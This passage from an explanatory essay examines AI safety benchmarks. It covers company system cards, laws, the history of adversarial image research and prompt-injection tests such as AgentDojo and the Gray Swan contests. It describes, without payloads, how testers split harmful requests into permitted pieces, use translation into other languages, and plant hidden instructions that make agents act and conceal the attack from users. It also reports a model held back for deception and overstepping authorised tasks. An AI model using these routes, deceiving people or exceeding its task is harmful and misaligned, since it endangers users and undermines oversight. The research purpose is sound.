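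Li and colleagues had only five participants, whom they found mainly through their own contacts and social media. The participants had worked on mental health, bias and toxicity, not on jailbreaks. Their uncertainty about who used their work may not be typical of jailbreak research, where the main benchmarks have had known users, including two of the largest AI companies.

### Which tests companies publish

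When companies release a new model, they usually publish a system card or model card that describes how they tested it. In May 2025, Anthropic included a section on StrongREJECT in its card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. OpenAI's card for GPT-5, released that August, also included StrongREJECT results. According to SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method*, GPT-5 performed about as well on StrongREJECT as two earlier models.

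OpenAI then replaced its StrongREJECT-based benchmark with a harder one that it developed from red-teaming exercises, according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). In the new test, the attacker can change strategy over several turns of a conversation, unlike in most of the benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed.

StrongREJECT is also missing from the contents list of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model with different safeguards. This doesn't show when or why Anthropic stopped reporting it. The company's main tests of harmful requests are now internal. One set covers 16 policy areas in seven languages. In another, a language model follows a description written by Anthropic's policy experts and plays a user who gradually steers the conversation towards something harmful.

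Google's reporting is harder to interpret. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* takes its content safety results from internal automated tests and gives only changes in scores, so readers can see whether a result improved but not how often the model fails. In 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 team had used JailbreakBench.

Companies still use some public or external tests. Anthropic still reports results on the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, a public test from 2021 that checks whether a model relies on social stereotypes. Mythos 5.1 scored 100% on the questions where the right answer is "unknown", so that half of the test can no longer show improvement. It scored 89.9% on the questions that contain enough information to answer.

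OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on HealthBench, a public test of health conversations, but recommends a newer version because leading models score close to the original's ceiling. It also reports a prompt injection test by Gray Swan, an outside company, with 1,810 attacks taken from competitions. The estimated attack success rate over 15 tries was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI retired two of its own prompt injection tests because recent models scored too high on them to be told apart.

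### What private tests add and hide

The private tests address several complaints about the research benchmarks. For Astra, OpenAI tested a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, half of them from an attacking model that it had not used in training. It also ran attackers that adapt over several turns. The model passes at a limit of n attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. Reporting results for different values of n shows how much the outcome depends on the number of attempts.

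In its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic lets an automated attacker call the model up to 400 times. The attacker learns when the safeguards block a request and can return to an earlier point to try something else. An automated check then determines whether the attacker achieved its goal, which is stronger evidence than a judge's opinion of a written answer.

Anthropic also hired outside testers. One company spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to help reproduce attacks on known software flaws, and reported 11 possible failures. In ten of them, the testers had split the job into requests that Anthropic's policy allows, so a judge that saw only one request and one reply would probably have found no failure. Four of those ten led to a working attack, each time with help from a second, less capable model.

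Access to user conversations gives companies another advantage. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company gives two very different results for harassment:

| Test material | Share of outputs that broke the harassment policy |
|---|---|
| Difficult examples selected from real use | 17.8% |
| A broadly representative sample of recent conversations | About 0.056% |

The first figure is more than 300 times the second. Difficult examples help developers find faults, while the representative sample gives a better idea of how often users encounter them. But OpenAI calls the method experimental and warns that its estimates sometimes have significant biases. Researchers outside OpenAI can't produce the second figure without access to the company's logs.

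Private tests can have the same faults as public ones. GPT-5.5 appeared to do worse than its predecessor on hate speech, scoring 0.868 against 0.943. OpenAI investigated and found that the judge had penalised the model for translating hateful text, which company policy allows. In the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI acknowledges that its prompt injection tests came from the same data it had used for training, so they could not show how the model would handle new attacks.

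Readers know about these problems only because the company disclosed them. OpenAI also warns that scores from different cards are generally not comparable, because its policies, judges and datasets change. Comparisons between companies are even harder when each writes its own requests and decides what counts as a failure. StrongREJECT was too easy for some purposes, but outsiders could inspect its questions and run them on any model.

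### Decisions about releases

OpenAI's own tests affected its releases in 2026. In August, the company said internal evaluations could not rule out that its Astra model had "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its risk framework. It responded by expanding its safety tests and pausing internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

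OpenAI released Astra in September with stronger safeguards, after concluding that it had reached the critical level. As evidence of improvement, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A refusal test therefore still contributed to the safety case, but it was not one of the public benchmarks.

Reuters reported in September 2026, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, that OpenAI had cancelled the planned October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The reported problems were more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. AdvBench and HarmBench don't measure either of these, so even excellent scores on both would not have addressed the company's concern.

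At Google, an internal forum reviews and approves model launches. Google (2026) also describes using logs and user feedback to monitor its products after release. These descriptions don't show how much weight the forum gives any particular test, and public benchmarks may still influence decisions that companies don't explain.

### What laws and standards require

Bengio and colleagues found in early 2026 that most efforts to manage AI risks were still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into law. Twelve companies had published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of their most capable models in 2025.

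The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the most specific about the risks. Developers who sign it agree to assess four severe risks from their most capable models: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Their safeguards must also withstand attacks such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning. But the code doesn't name a benchmark, set a pass mark or specify how many attempts an attacker gets. It treats benchmarks as one possible method, alongside others such as red-teaming.

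California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. The law defines such a risk partly by its scale, for example more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in a single incident. It leaves developers to choose the tests and decide what resources to assume an attacker has.

New York's RAISE Act similarly requires developers to plan and report without prescribing a benchmark. From January 2027, developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

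The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers of frontier models, starting in 2028. Requiring an audit is different from requiring a test, because an auditor could check whether a company followed its own framework without judging whether its jailbreak tests were any good.

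Standards bodies have been more specific, but their standards are voluntary. Developers can use the taxonomy of attacks from NIST, the US standards institute, to write a threat model, but it doesn't include a test or specify which attackers a product must resist.

Of these six laws and standards, only MLCommons' AILuminate is a test. It grades a system's safety by its answers to prompts in 12 categories of harm, and developers can't see some of the prompts in advance. The main test covers users who ask directly for something harmful. MLCommons tests disguised requests in a separate jailbreak benchmark.

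Under its compliance framework for the California law and the EU code, Anthropic hires outside evaluators, whose findings contribute to its risk assessments and launch decisions. It still runs most evaluations itself. In this case, legal duties seem to have supported outside testing without making any research benchmark compulsory.

### Will companies ignore the benchmarks or have to pass them?

There is more evidence that the older jailbreak benchmarks are losing influence at the largest companies than that they are becoming compulsory. OpenAI replaced StrongREJECT, and the laws don't require companies to use it. This limits the direct harm from a narrow research setting, but also the benefit of improving a public benchmark, since companies may never use the better version.

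Compliance could still give public benchmarks a new role. Auditors and government buyers have to justify their decisions to other people, and a published test with a simple grade makes that easier. There is a precedent in computer benchmarks, which Hardy and colleagues trace to tests for choosing hardware. Public agencies valued standard tests because they had to compare suppliers fairly, while private buyers could choose cheaper and less rigorous methods.

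Official interest in how to run benchmarks is also growing. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 NIST draft on automated benchmark evaluations, and suggest that bodies like NIST could tell benchmark developers how people use their work. One participant in their study thought benchmarks could help put government regulations into practice and hold companies to account without relying on the companies' own testing. This is a good reason to have some common tests, because without them a company can choose the questions, grade the answers and decide which results to publish.

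A fixed public test would be a poor condition for releasing a model, because developers could train on the prompts and a regulator might take years to replace them. More generally, Bengio and colleagues warn that governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive evidence.

Regulators could reduce this risk by treating a failure as more informative than a pass. Hardy and colleagues mention a similar practice in environmental science, where water-quality benchmarks help officials rule out negligible risks and decide what to investigate, but are not meant to settle a decision alone. Regulators would then look more closely at a model that complied with many plain requests for malicious code, but would not automatically clear one that refused them all.

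## Does early standardization narrow what researchers study?

The standard tests leave out much of the recorded harm, and one explanation is that researchers settled on those tests too early. Once a subfield has an accepted attacker, dataset and score, papers that use them are easier to write, compare and publish. Researchers may then neglect questions that don't fit the standard setup.

The gap between tests and harm doesn't prove this. Researchers might neglect the same harms if no benchmark existed, because studying them costs too much or because only companies have the data. Better evidence would come from checking what the causal claim predicts:

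- After a benchmark appears, research concentrates on fewer datasets and attacks.
- Surprising findings tend to come from work outside the standard setting.
- Subfields with less agreement study a wider range of problems.

### Small changes to images

The best precedent comes from research on image classifiers. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that they could change the label a leading classifier gave an image by altering the image so slightly that a person would usually see no difference. Ian Goodfellow, Szegedy and another colleague then helped turn this discovery into a problem on which researchers could score their results.

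Under the rule that became standard, the attacker gets a random test image and may change every pixel, but only by a small fixed amount. A common limit is 8/255, or 8 steps on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255. The score is:

error under attack = share of test images for which f(x + δ) ≠ y

Here x is the image, y is its correct label, δ is the most damaging change the attacker can find within the limit, and f(x + δ) is the model's label for the altered image. If a model mislabels 50 of 1,000 unaltered images and the attacker finds changes that fool it on another 400, its error rises from 5% to 45%.

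This rule made progress measurable. Anyone could check whether an attack stayed within the limit, and software could search for damaging changes. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, later ranked defences under such limits.

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues asked which real attackers the rule described. They found that well over fifty recent papers followed essentially the same rules, although many never stated them clearly. They then looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need to make changes nobody could see, and found no convincing example.

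The attackers researchers found had much more freedom. People who illegally stream a boxing match have to get past an automated copyright check, but their viewers will put up with heavy cropping or a recording of a television screen. Spammers make their images from scratch, so they have no original to stay close to. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over without knowing anything about machine learning.

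The limit is also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel is hard to see, but it usually exceeds the limit because it changes many individual pixels by large amounts.

Gilmer and colleagues tested how far protection under the rule extended, using the best available defence for a dataset of handwritten digits. Other researchers had repeatedly tried and failed to break this defence within its limit. Gilmer and colleagues ignored the limit and changed only the background, leaving each digit easy to read, and the defence gave no protection. They also drew a line across each image at random, and typically needed about six tries to cause an error. The defence's developers had never promised to stop such attacks, but the results show how little their success carried over to a slightly different attacker.

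Scores within the rule were often wrong too. Finding the most damaging change is generally intractable, so researchers used approximate searches, and a weak search can make a defence look stronger than it is. Three re-examinations found that 18 defences were less robust than their developers had reported. Some papers reported better protection against a stronger attacker than against a weaker one, which can't be right because the stronger attacker could copy the weaker one.

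Many defences also caused models to make more mistakes on ordinary images. Gilmer and colleagues point out that this helps an attacker who just submits unaltered images until the model gets one wrong.

Goodfellow co-wrote the critique but disagreed with part of it. Goodfellow thought the right trade-off between ordinary errors and errors under attack depends on how often attackers are present. For example, one defended model was a better choice than an undefended one only if attackers who followed the rule were present at least 7.1% of the time. Goodfellow also thought research on small changes could be worthwhile as basic science, even without an immediate security use.

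A decade of this work produced some useful methods, including adversarial training and defences with a mathematical guarantee that no change within the limit will succeed. But Rando and colleagues consider even this simple problem largely unsolved and think many tests of defences still lack rigour.

Goodfellow and the other originators meant the rule as a toy problem and hoped that solving it would also help with harder ones. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the best solutions instead optimised the score directly and did not seem to work against other kinds of attacker.

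The case fits the claim that standardization narrows research, since dozens of papers studied an attacker that few people needed to fear. Researchers had worked on spam and malware for years, and most of the new defence papers had little connection with that work. But nobody knows what the defence researchers would otherwise have studied. Many may have joined the field because the discovery about images was so surprising. If so, they would probably not have worked on spam filters.

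### Concentration across machine learning

Evidence from machine learning as a whole gives a better idea of how common such concentration is. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) examined which datasets researchers used in 26,691 papers on 133 tasks, such as face recognition and sentiment analysis. It measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. The coefficient is 0 if researchers use all of a task's datasets equally often and 1 if they use only one of them.

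Between 2015 and 2020, the coefficient rose by an estimated 0.113, after allowing for the size and age of each research community. The median reached 0.60, the value a task with four datasets would have if researchers used one of them 28 times and each of the others four times.

Researchers had new datasets available, so a shortage does not explain the concentration. In the median community, 62.5% of the datasets had been made for its own task, but 57.8% of uses were of datasets borrowed from other tasks. Across the whole collection, datasets introduced by twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all uses.

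These figures support the prediction about concentration, but only indirectly. Koch and colleagues compared calendar years, not the periods before and after a particular benchmark appeared. The increase was also weaker in language research, the area closest to work on chatbots, and whether concentration rose or fell there depended on the statistical model. Counting datasets also doesn't measure the range of questions studied, because a hundred papers could use one dataset to study a hundred different things.

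Koch and colleagues also give good reasons for some concentration. A community has to use a benchmark heavily to find out whether it is any good, and some data, such as medical records, are available to only a few institutions.

Koch and Peterson (2024) argue in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* that benchmarks first rescued AI research and later helped to narrow it. Their history draws on 45 interviews, archives and an analysis of 90,000 papers.

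Until the late 1980s, AI researchers belonged to rival camps with no agreed way to settle their disputes. DARPA, the US military's research agency, then began to hold competitions, each on a specific task with a single score. In the first, in 1987, a speech recognition system built on hand-written rules competed against a statistical model of a kind that linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering". The statistical model won narrowly that year and decisively the next.

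Something similar happened in 2012, when a neural network won the ImageNet image recognition contest by a wide margin after years of such networks being out of favour. Benchmarks helped unfashionable methods succeed on both occasions.

AI research narrowed from 2013, as publications on deep learning, which uses large neural networks, grew very rapidly and work on the main alternatives stagnated. Koch and Peterson call the result a monoculture. They partly blame benchmarks, because when a paper needs a top score to be published, the safest approach is to slightly modify the current best method. They also blame powerful graphics chips, very large datasets and funding from a few technology companies.

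The timing suggests that these other causes mattered a great deal. Researchers used benchmarks for about 25 years while several families of methods competed, each becoming popular at different times. The field narrowed when one family benefited far more than the others from extra data and computing power. Koch and Peterson add that peer review and mathematical theory had previously encouraged researchers to value simplicity and efficiency as well as accuracy. A benchmark is probably more likely to narrow a field when reviewers reward little besides benchmark scores.

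This history is mainly about methods, whereas the complaint about safety research is that it studies too few problems. A benchmark sets the problem researchers work on but lets them compete using any method.

The choice of problem can influence the choice of method. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* gives the example of chess in the 1960s, when AI researchers concentrated on searching many moves ahead, because this worked best in chess, and neglected other problems and approaches. Benchmarks are often intended to redirect research. The US government spent more than $6.5 million on a face recognition programme between 1993 and 1998 to attract researchers to a subject that interested the Defense Department.

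The paper mainly criticizes benchmarks that people treat as measures of a general ability, such as GLUE, a test of language understanding. GLUE's developers began with 30 proposals from an informal survey of colleagues, then selected eight or nine tasks partly for practical reasons such as licensing and format. Many researchers still took a high score as progress towards understanding language in general. People would make the same mistake if they treated a list of a hundred forbidden requests as a measure of "safety".

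### The case for more precise problems

Benchmarks also have a strong record. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". According to statistical theory, researchers should have locked test data away, but they put it online for everyone to use, and the field still advanced.

Rando and colleagues think that adversarial research on language models needs more of this discipline. Researchers made slow progress in defending against small changes to images, even though they could define the attack, search for it automatically and count the errors. Research on language models lacks most of these advantages. It relies on fallible judges, has no natural limit on the attacker and often uses commercial models that change without notice. Automated searches work poorly on text, and people still find better attacks by hand.

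If a defence blocks every attack in a study, nobody can tell whether the defence was strong or the attacks were weak. Rando and colleagues warn that another decade of research could pass this way without meaningful progress.

They apply the argument to jailbreaks, harmful fine-tuning and backdoors. Jailbreaks have all of these problems. In harmful fine-tuning, where the attacker can change the model itself, an evaluator has to search a space that is often a thousand times larger, with many more settings to get wrong. For backdoors, a rigorous experiment compares a poisoned model with a clean one trained from scratch, and a single training run for a leading model can cost millions of dollars.

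The strongest objection is that researchers were right to give up artificial limits. Defences would have been easier to rank if researchers had only studied jailbreaks that add a short piece of text before the request or change a few words. But real attackers would have ignored these limits, just as they ignored the limit on pixel changes. On this view, the field looks less successful because it has taken on the real problem.

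Rando and colleagues respond that a paper revealing a serious weakness in a real system can be valuable even if "harm" remains vague, but a paper aimed at scientific understanding should study a precise problem. They argue that researchers who can't solve precise problems have little hope of solving vague ones.

This division is reasonable, but the image research supports only half of it. The precise rule let critics show that 18 defences were weaker than claimed, which would have been much harder if each team had defined its own attacker. But the rule did not lead to protection against other attackers. Defining a problem precisely seems more useful for exposing false claims than for deciding which dangers to study.

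Rando and colleagues also respond to three optimistic views. One is that jailbreaks should be easier to stop than image attacks, because an image classifier must still recognise cats after it learns to resist attacks, whereas a chatbot never needs to explain how to build a bomb. They reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless questions. Anthropic's outside testers used a similar method in 2026.

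Another view is that several imperfect safeguards may be enough together. Rando and colleagues accept that such systems protect users, but worry that the systems are too secret and complex to test thoroughly.

The last counterargument they consider is that newer models are already harder to attack. They accept that this may be true of typical attacks, but see little improvement against the best ones. Their title says that the field is making no progress, which is a stronger claim than this argument supports. Reducing the number of successful attacks is useful, even if it is not enough where one success could do great damage.

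The criticisms that jailbreak research is too narrow and that it is too loosely defined can both be true. In the threat model (s, D, C), D stands for the requests that attackers want answered and C for the conditions under which attackers work. The standard setting is narrow in D because it relies on a few short lists of requests, and loose in C because it usually allows any wording and often any number of tries. Researchers could set clearer limits on the attacker and also test many more kinds of harm.

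### Other reasons for the gap

Published safety research has a gap that benchmarks alone are unlikely to explain. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers from January 2020 to March 2025 with authors at five leading AI companies or six US universities. Only 4% of the company papers and 6% of the university papers covered a group of high-stakes subjects that included persuasion, misinformation, and medical and financial uses.

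The shares may be too low, because Strauss and colleagues identified these subjects by searching titles and abstracts for keywords. A jailbreak paper could test requests for misinformation without mentioning them in its abstract. The companies may also have done unpublished work. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, which sorted 80 papers from three companies into nine approaches, mentions that companies may have good reasons to keep some safety research private.

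Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and unequal access to data. Companies can see how their products fail but have reasons to downplay the failures. University researchers have less to lose from publishing bad news but can't see the companies' records of conversations and incidents.

Limited access to data can't be the only cause, because companies should then have published much more on these subjects than universities did, and nor can commercial incentives, because the university share should then have been well above 6%. The two causes together could explain why both shares are low. A preference in both groups for problems with established tests could also explain it, and the count can't separate these possibilities.

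Closed models are also difficult to study because outside researchers may not know which filters a commercial chatbot uses or whether the company has recently changed them. This favours experiments on small open models, whichever benchmark researchers use.

Some harms would be hard to study even with full access. A researcher can't ethically encourage a vulnerable teenager to depend on a chatbot to see what happens. Records of real conversations raise privacy problems, and a company that shares them may be sued. These limits probably explain much of why researchers neglect harm that develops over months.

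Cost matters most in backdoor research, where it helps explain why experiments on large models came late. It also encouraged researchers on harmful fine-tuning to use LoRA. But cost is a poor explanation for why jailbreak tests used single requests in English, since adding a second turn to a conversation or translating a request into Spanish costs very little. The influence of the standard setting is a better explanation, because a single English request is easier to judge and to compare with earlier results.

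Publication incentives are harder to treat as a separate cause because they are one way a benchmark could narrow a field. Koch and Peterson report that a top benchmark score gradually became necessary, though not sufficient, for acceptance at major machine learning venues. Tiansheng Huang and colleagues describe a milder version of this pressure in their survey of harmful fine-tuning, where they tell newcomers that reviewers are less likely to question GPT-4 as a judge. If reviewers gave equal credit for a well-argued new test, an established benchmark would probably have less influence on what people study.

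### What happened in the three subfields

Research on jailbreaks most clearly supports the prediction about concentration. Early papers used many different set-ups, while later ones drew repeatedly on the same four related sets of requests. But the evidence that researchers were still using those sets in 2026 comes from only a handful of papers. A yearly Gini coefficient for jailbreak papers would be much stronger evidence, particularly if it rose soon after a benchmark appeared.

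Backdoor researchers concentrated on a setting inherited from work on image classifiers. They carried much of the image-classifier test over to text and kept stating the amount of poisoned data as a percentage.

Harmful fine-tuning is a less clear example of early standardization narrowing research. Fewer than half of the defences in Huang's survey used the most common source of harmful data. Papers agreed much more closely on the attack, even though the survey was still calling for a standard benchmark. Researchers can evidently converge without one, by copying earlier experiments or choosing whatever takes the fewest resources.

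Surprising findings have come from both outside and within standard setups. Researchers discovered emergent misalignment outside the default fine-tuning experiment. A team that questioned the usual practice of measuring poisoned data as a percentage of training data found that a backdoor needs a nearly constant number of poisoned documents. On the other hand, the paper that introduced AdvBench also showed that automated jailbreaks made on open models worked on commercial ones. Qi and colleagues overturned claims about two fine-tuning defences by repeating the developers' own tests several times.

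These examples can't show that unconventional work is more likely to produce surprises. That would require knowing how many unconventional projects found nothing, and people rarely publish or remember those. A result that fits an established experiment may also seem less surprising because readers expected something like it.

The evidence least supports the prediction that less standardized fields study a wider range of problems. Harmful fine-tuning research had no widely accepted benchmark for its first two years, yet most of its defence papers tested only the simplest attack. TamperBench and HarmBench covered a wider range of attacks than most researchers working separately did, although each still reflects choices about which harms to include and how to score them.

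## How can a field keep a shared test and still find new risks?

Researchers have proposed several ways to keep a shared benchmark and still look for the risks it leaves out. Some proposals involve only better documentation. Others add new tasks, attacks or evaluators, which makes new results harder to compare with old ones.

### Changes to the design of benchmarks

After reviewing 210 safety benchmarks, Yu and colleagues made ten recommendations. The easiest to follow is that developers should state what their benchmark leaves out. For example, Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain that AgentDojo, a shared test for prompt injection, does not cover a user who gives an agent several tasks in a row without clearing its context. In that situation, a hidden instruction could tell the agent to wait for a task that suits the attacker. Two years later, *Bad Memory* (2026) examined a related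 danger, in which an agent saves a malicious instruction to its memory and follows it in later sessions. Other researchers can use a list of known gaps to decide where to look, but developers can't list gaps they haven't noticed.

Yu and colleagues also want developers to number each version of a benchmark and record whatever could change a score, including the exact model, the date, the settings and the judge's instructions. They did this for their own test of how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental health problems. Its judge, a language model, agreed exactly with an expert on only 77% of 30 sampled answers, so a later team may well want to replace it. The records would help that team work out how much of any change in scores came from the new judge, unless the company had withdrawn the tested model.

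Another recommendation is to base tests on real use. WildTeaming, for example, draws on large collections of conversations between users and chatbots. Such data can show how common each kind of request is, so researchers can weight failures by prevalence, as in the earlier example. It can also show that a category is too broad. Yu and colleagues cite research in which prompts labelled "violent wrongdoing" split into distinct groups, including practical planning and fictional role-play. The main drawbacks are privacy risks and limited access to the data. Each new sample also changes the mix of requests, so the same model can score differently.

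The most ambitious recommendation is open-ended search. Ethan Perez and colleagues had language models write large numbers of test questions, then looked for failures they had not specified in advance. They found cases of inverse scaling, where larger models behave worse than smaller ones. This kind of search can suggest risks to investigate, but it doesn't produce scores that other teams can compare.

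The evidence for these recommendations is mostly indirect. Yu and colleagues show that existing benchmarks have gaps and that safety engineers in other fields have ways of dealing with similar ones, but they have not shown that benchmarks that follow the recommendations predict harm better. They also warn that the extra work could widen the gap between rich and poor research groups.

### Evaluators from other places

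Several studies have found that automated attackers discover more weaknesses than human testers do, faster and at lower cost. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, accepts this result but not the conclusion that human testers are becoming unnecessary. An automated attacker searches a human-written list of harms, and even a thorough search can't reveal that the list is incomplete. Gaikwad thinks people who know where and how a system is used are more likely to notice a missing harm.

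The argument draws partly on the history of cryptography. In 1993, Ross Anderson found that almost all cash machine fraud exploited faulty implementation or human procedures, while academic cryptographers had concentrated on the mathematics. Researchers with other backgrounds later showed that an attacker could recover a secret key by measuring how long a computer took to use it.

To look for a similar gap in AI safety, Gaikwad sampled 100 HarmBench requests and machine-translated them into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered the requests in English and the five other languages, and a small safety classifier labelled each answer. The experiment took about two hours on a laptop.

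Gaikwad dropped the 25 copyright requests because they turned out to measure the model's language ability. The model could reproduce English song lyrics but couldn't write fluent lyrics in Yoruba. On the other 75 requests, the classifier found no unsafe answers in English and between five and eight in each of the other languages, or 35 of 375 answers (9.3%) across those languages. HarmBench's contextual requests, which come with background material, made up a third of the prompts but led to 24 of the 35 unsafe answers.

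Gaikwad reports that a difference this large would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.0013). That calculation treats the 375 answers as independent, but they come from the same 75 requests in five languages, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than it would be with 375 independent answers. No speaker of the languages checked the labels. Gaikwad describes the rates as a lower bound because requests written by local people might cause more failures, but the classifier could also have flagged harmless answers, which would make the rates too high.

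The experiment supports only part of the argument. It shows that an English test can miss failures in other languages, but the harms were already in HarmBench, and software did the translating and labelling. A person had to decide to test Yoruba, but did not need to know Yoruba or live in Nigeria. The case for outside evaluators would be stronger if they found a harm that automated tools had missed. Gaikwad cites UbuntuGuard, a benchmark built from queries by 155 African experts. Its results showed that English-centred tests overstate how safe models are in other languages.

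Gaikwad agrees that developers can help by fixing harms that a shared test missed once they learn about them after release, and points out that a 2023 study of GPT-4 had reported a 79% success rate for jailbreaks in less widely used languages. But developers can only fix the problems they hear about, and incident databases rely mostly on English-language news. Updating a model more often doesn't help people whose complaints never reach developers. This is a good argument about public databases, but it is weaker for companies that host their own models, because their logs contain conversations in many languages, though somebody still has to recognise the harm in them.

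Gaikwad names results that would count against the thesis. One would be that an automated attacker starting from an English-centred list found local harms as often as local evaluators did. Another would be evidence that incident reports reach developers equally quickly in every language.

The practical proposal is to score how well a method searches a stated threat model separately from how quickly evaluators find harms that nobody had catalogued. The second score would be hard to standardize, because a team could raise it by splitting one new harm into five. But funding evaluators in more countries doesn't require such a score. Gaikwad suggests making this funding a regular expense and requiring benchmarks to state which languages, legal systems and settings they cover.

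### A test that other people can extend

In AgentDojo, an agent does a simulated job, such as paying a bill, and the material it reads contains an attacker's instructions. Ordinary code then checks the simulated bank account or inbox to determine whether the agent did the user's job and whether it did the attacker's. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an instruction that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

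AgentDojo, a test of prompt injection attacks on AI agents, lets other researchers add jobs, attacks and defences rather than relying on a fixed set of attacks. The first version had 97 user jobs and 27 attacker goals, which combined into 629 test cases. In early tests, one simple defence made the agent choose its tools before it read any outside material. This reduced the attack success rate to 7.5%, but in 17% of the cases the tools needed for the job were also enough for the attack.

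The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, later spent several days extending AgentDojo. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes new attacker goals, including running an untrusted program on the user's computer, stealing files in bulk and sending personalised phishing emails. The tested agent, which used a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, often carried out each of the three.

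CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute also wrote new attacks for this model. They used some of the office jobs to develop the attacks and others to test them. The best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time and the best new one 81%.

Some of these additions returned to the shared test. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *AgentDojo-Inspect*, published under CAISI's former name, records that the original project adopted most of the bug fixes and the new tasks on data theft. The environment for running untrusted programs remained in the US version. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, a version for the UK institute's testing software, shows how much the main suites had grown:

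| Suite | Test cases in 2024 | Test cases in the later version |
|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar and files) | 40 × 6 = 240 | 40 × 14 = 560 |
| Slack | 21 × 5 = 105 | 20 × 5 = 100 |
| Travel | 20 × 7 = 140 | 20 × 7 = 140 |
| Banking | 16 × 9 = 144 | 16 × 9 = 144 |
| Total | 629 | 944 |

Each product is the number of user jobs times the number of attacker goals. Workspace supplied 38% of the cases in 2024 and 59% in the later version, so it counts for more in any average over all the cases. Suppose attacks on an agent succeed 20% of the time in Workspace and 60% of the time elsewhere. The overall rate would be about 45% on the old test and 36% on the new one, even though the agent had not improved.

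Published scores differ between versions. With the same standard attack, GPT-4o has an attack success rate of 47.7% on the original leaderboard and 31.4% in the Inspect Evals version. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate rises slightly, from 7.3% to 8.5%. The mix of cases, corrected checks or different agent software may explain part of these differences. Because the two models' scores changed in opposite directions, subtracting a fixed amount would not convert old scores into new ones.

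Many of the changes to AgentDojo were corrections. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of agentdojo* lists repeated repairs to the benchmark's checks, including one that could record an attack as failed even when the agent had done what the attacker wanted. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found cases in which the attacker's text replaced the bill the agent was supposed to pay, so the agent could not finish the job even if it ignored the attack. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (November 2026) reported that a check in the banking suite accepts any payment to the attacker, even if the subject line lacks the required information. Leaving such mistakes uncorrected would keep the scores comparable but wrong.

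Making a test extensible does not ensure that people use the extensions. *SecPO* (2026), which presents a defence, names the version of AgentDojo it used, as Yu and colleagues recommend. It ran the old standard attack on all the jobs but adaptive attacks on only 80 combinations, none of them in banking. A likely reason is that every adaptive attempt requires a complete run of the agent.

Researchers have still found new risks by building on the shared environment. *AutoDojo* found that attacks succeed much more often when the user lets a document determine the action than when the user names it. Other risks needed a new test. *AgentDyn* (2026) points out that AgentDojo's tasks average only about three steps, and offers longer ones that involve more applications.

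### Contests that refresh the attacks

Public contests are another way to keep attacks current. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, ran one in March and April 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios, and succeeded more than 62,000 times. Instructions hidden in outside material worked 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat.

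The organisers selected 4,700 successful attacks for a benchmark called ART. Many of these attacks also worked on models that had not been in the contest. The organisers planned to keep ART private so that developers could not train on it, and to update it through later contests.

Gray Swan's next large study used a different test. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest with 464 participants, 13 models and 41 new scenarios. The contest added agents that write code or operate a computer screen. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent also hid it from the user in its final reply. Earlier tests had largely missed this concealment, which is dangerous because a user who sees nothing wrong has no reason to undo the damage.

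Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. The 2,679 attacks selected from the contest form a new benchmark instead of an addition to ART. Dziemian and colleagues list ART as a benchmark that does not receive updates, despite the earlier plan to update it. They promised to repeat their own contest every quarter with new scenarios and models. They have kept that promise so far, since the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds in late 2025, early 2026, April, June, July and August.

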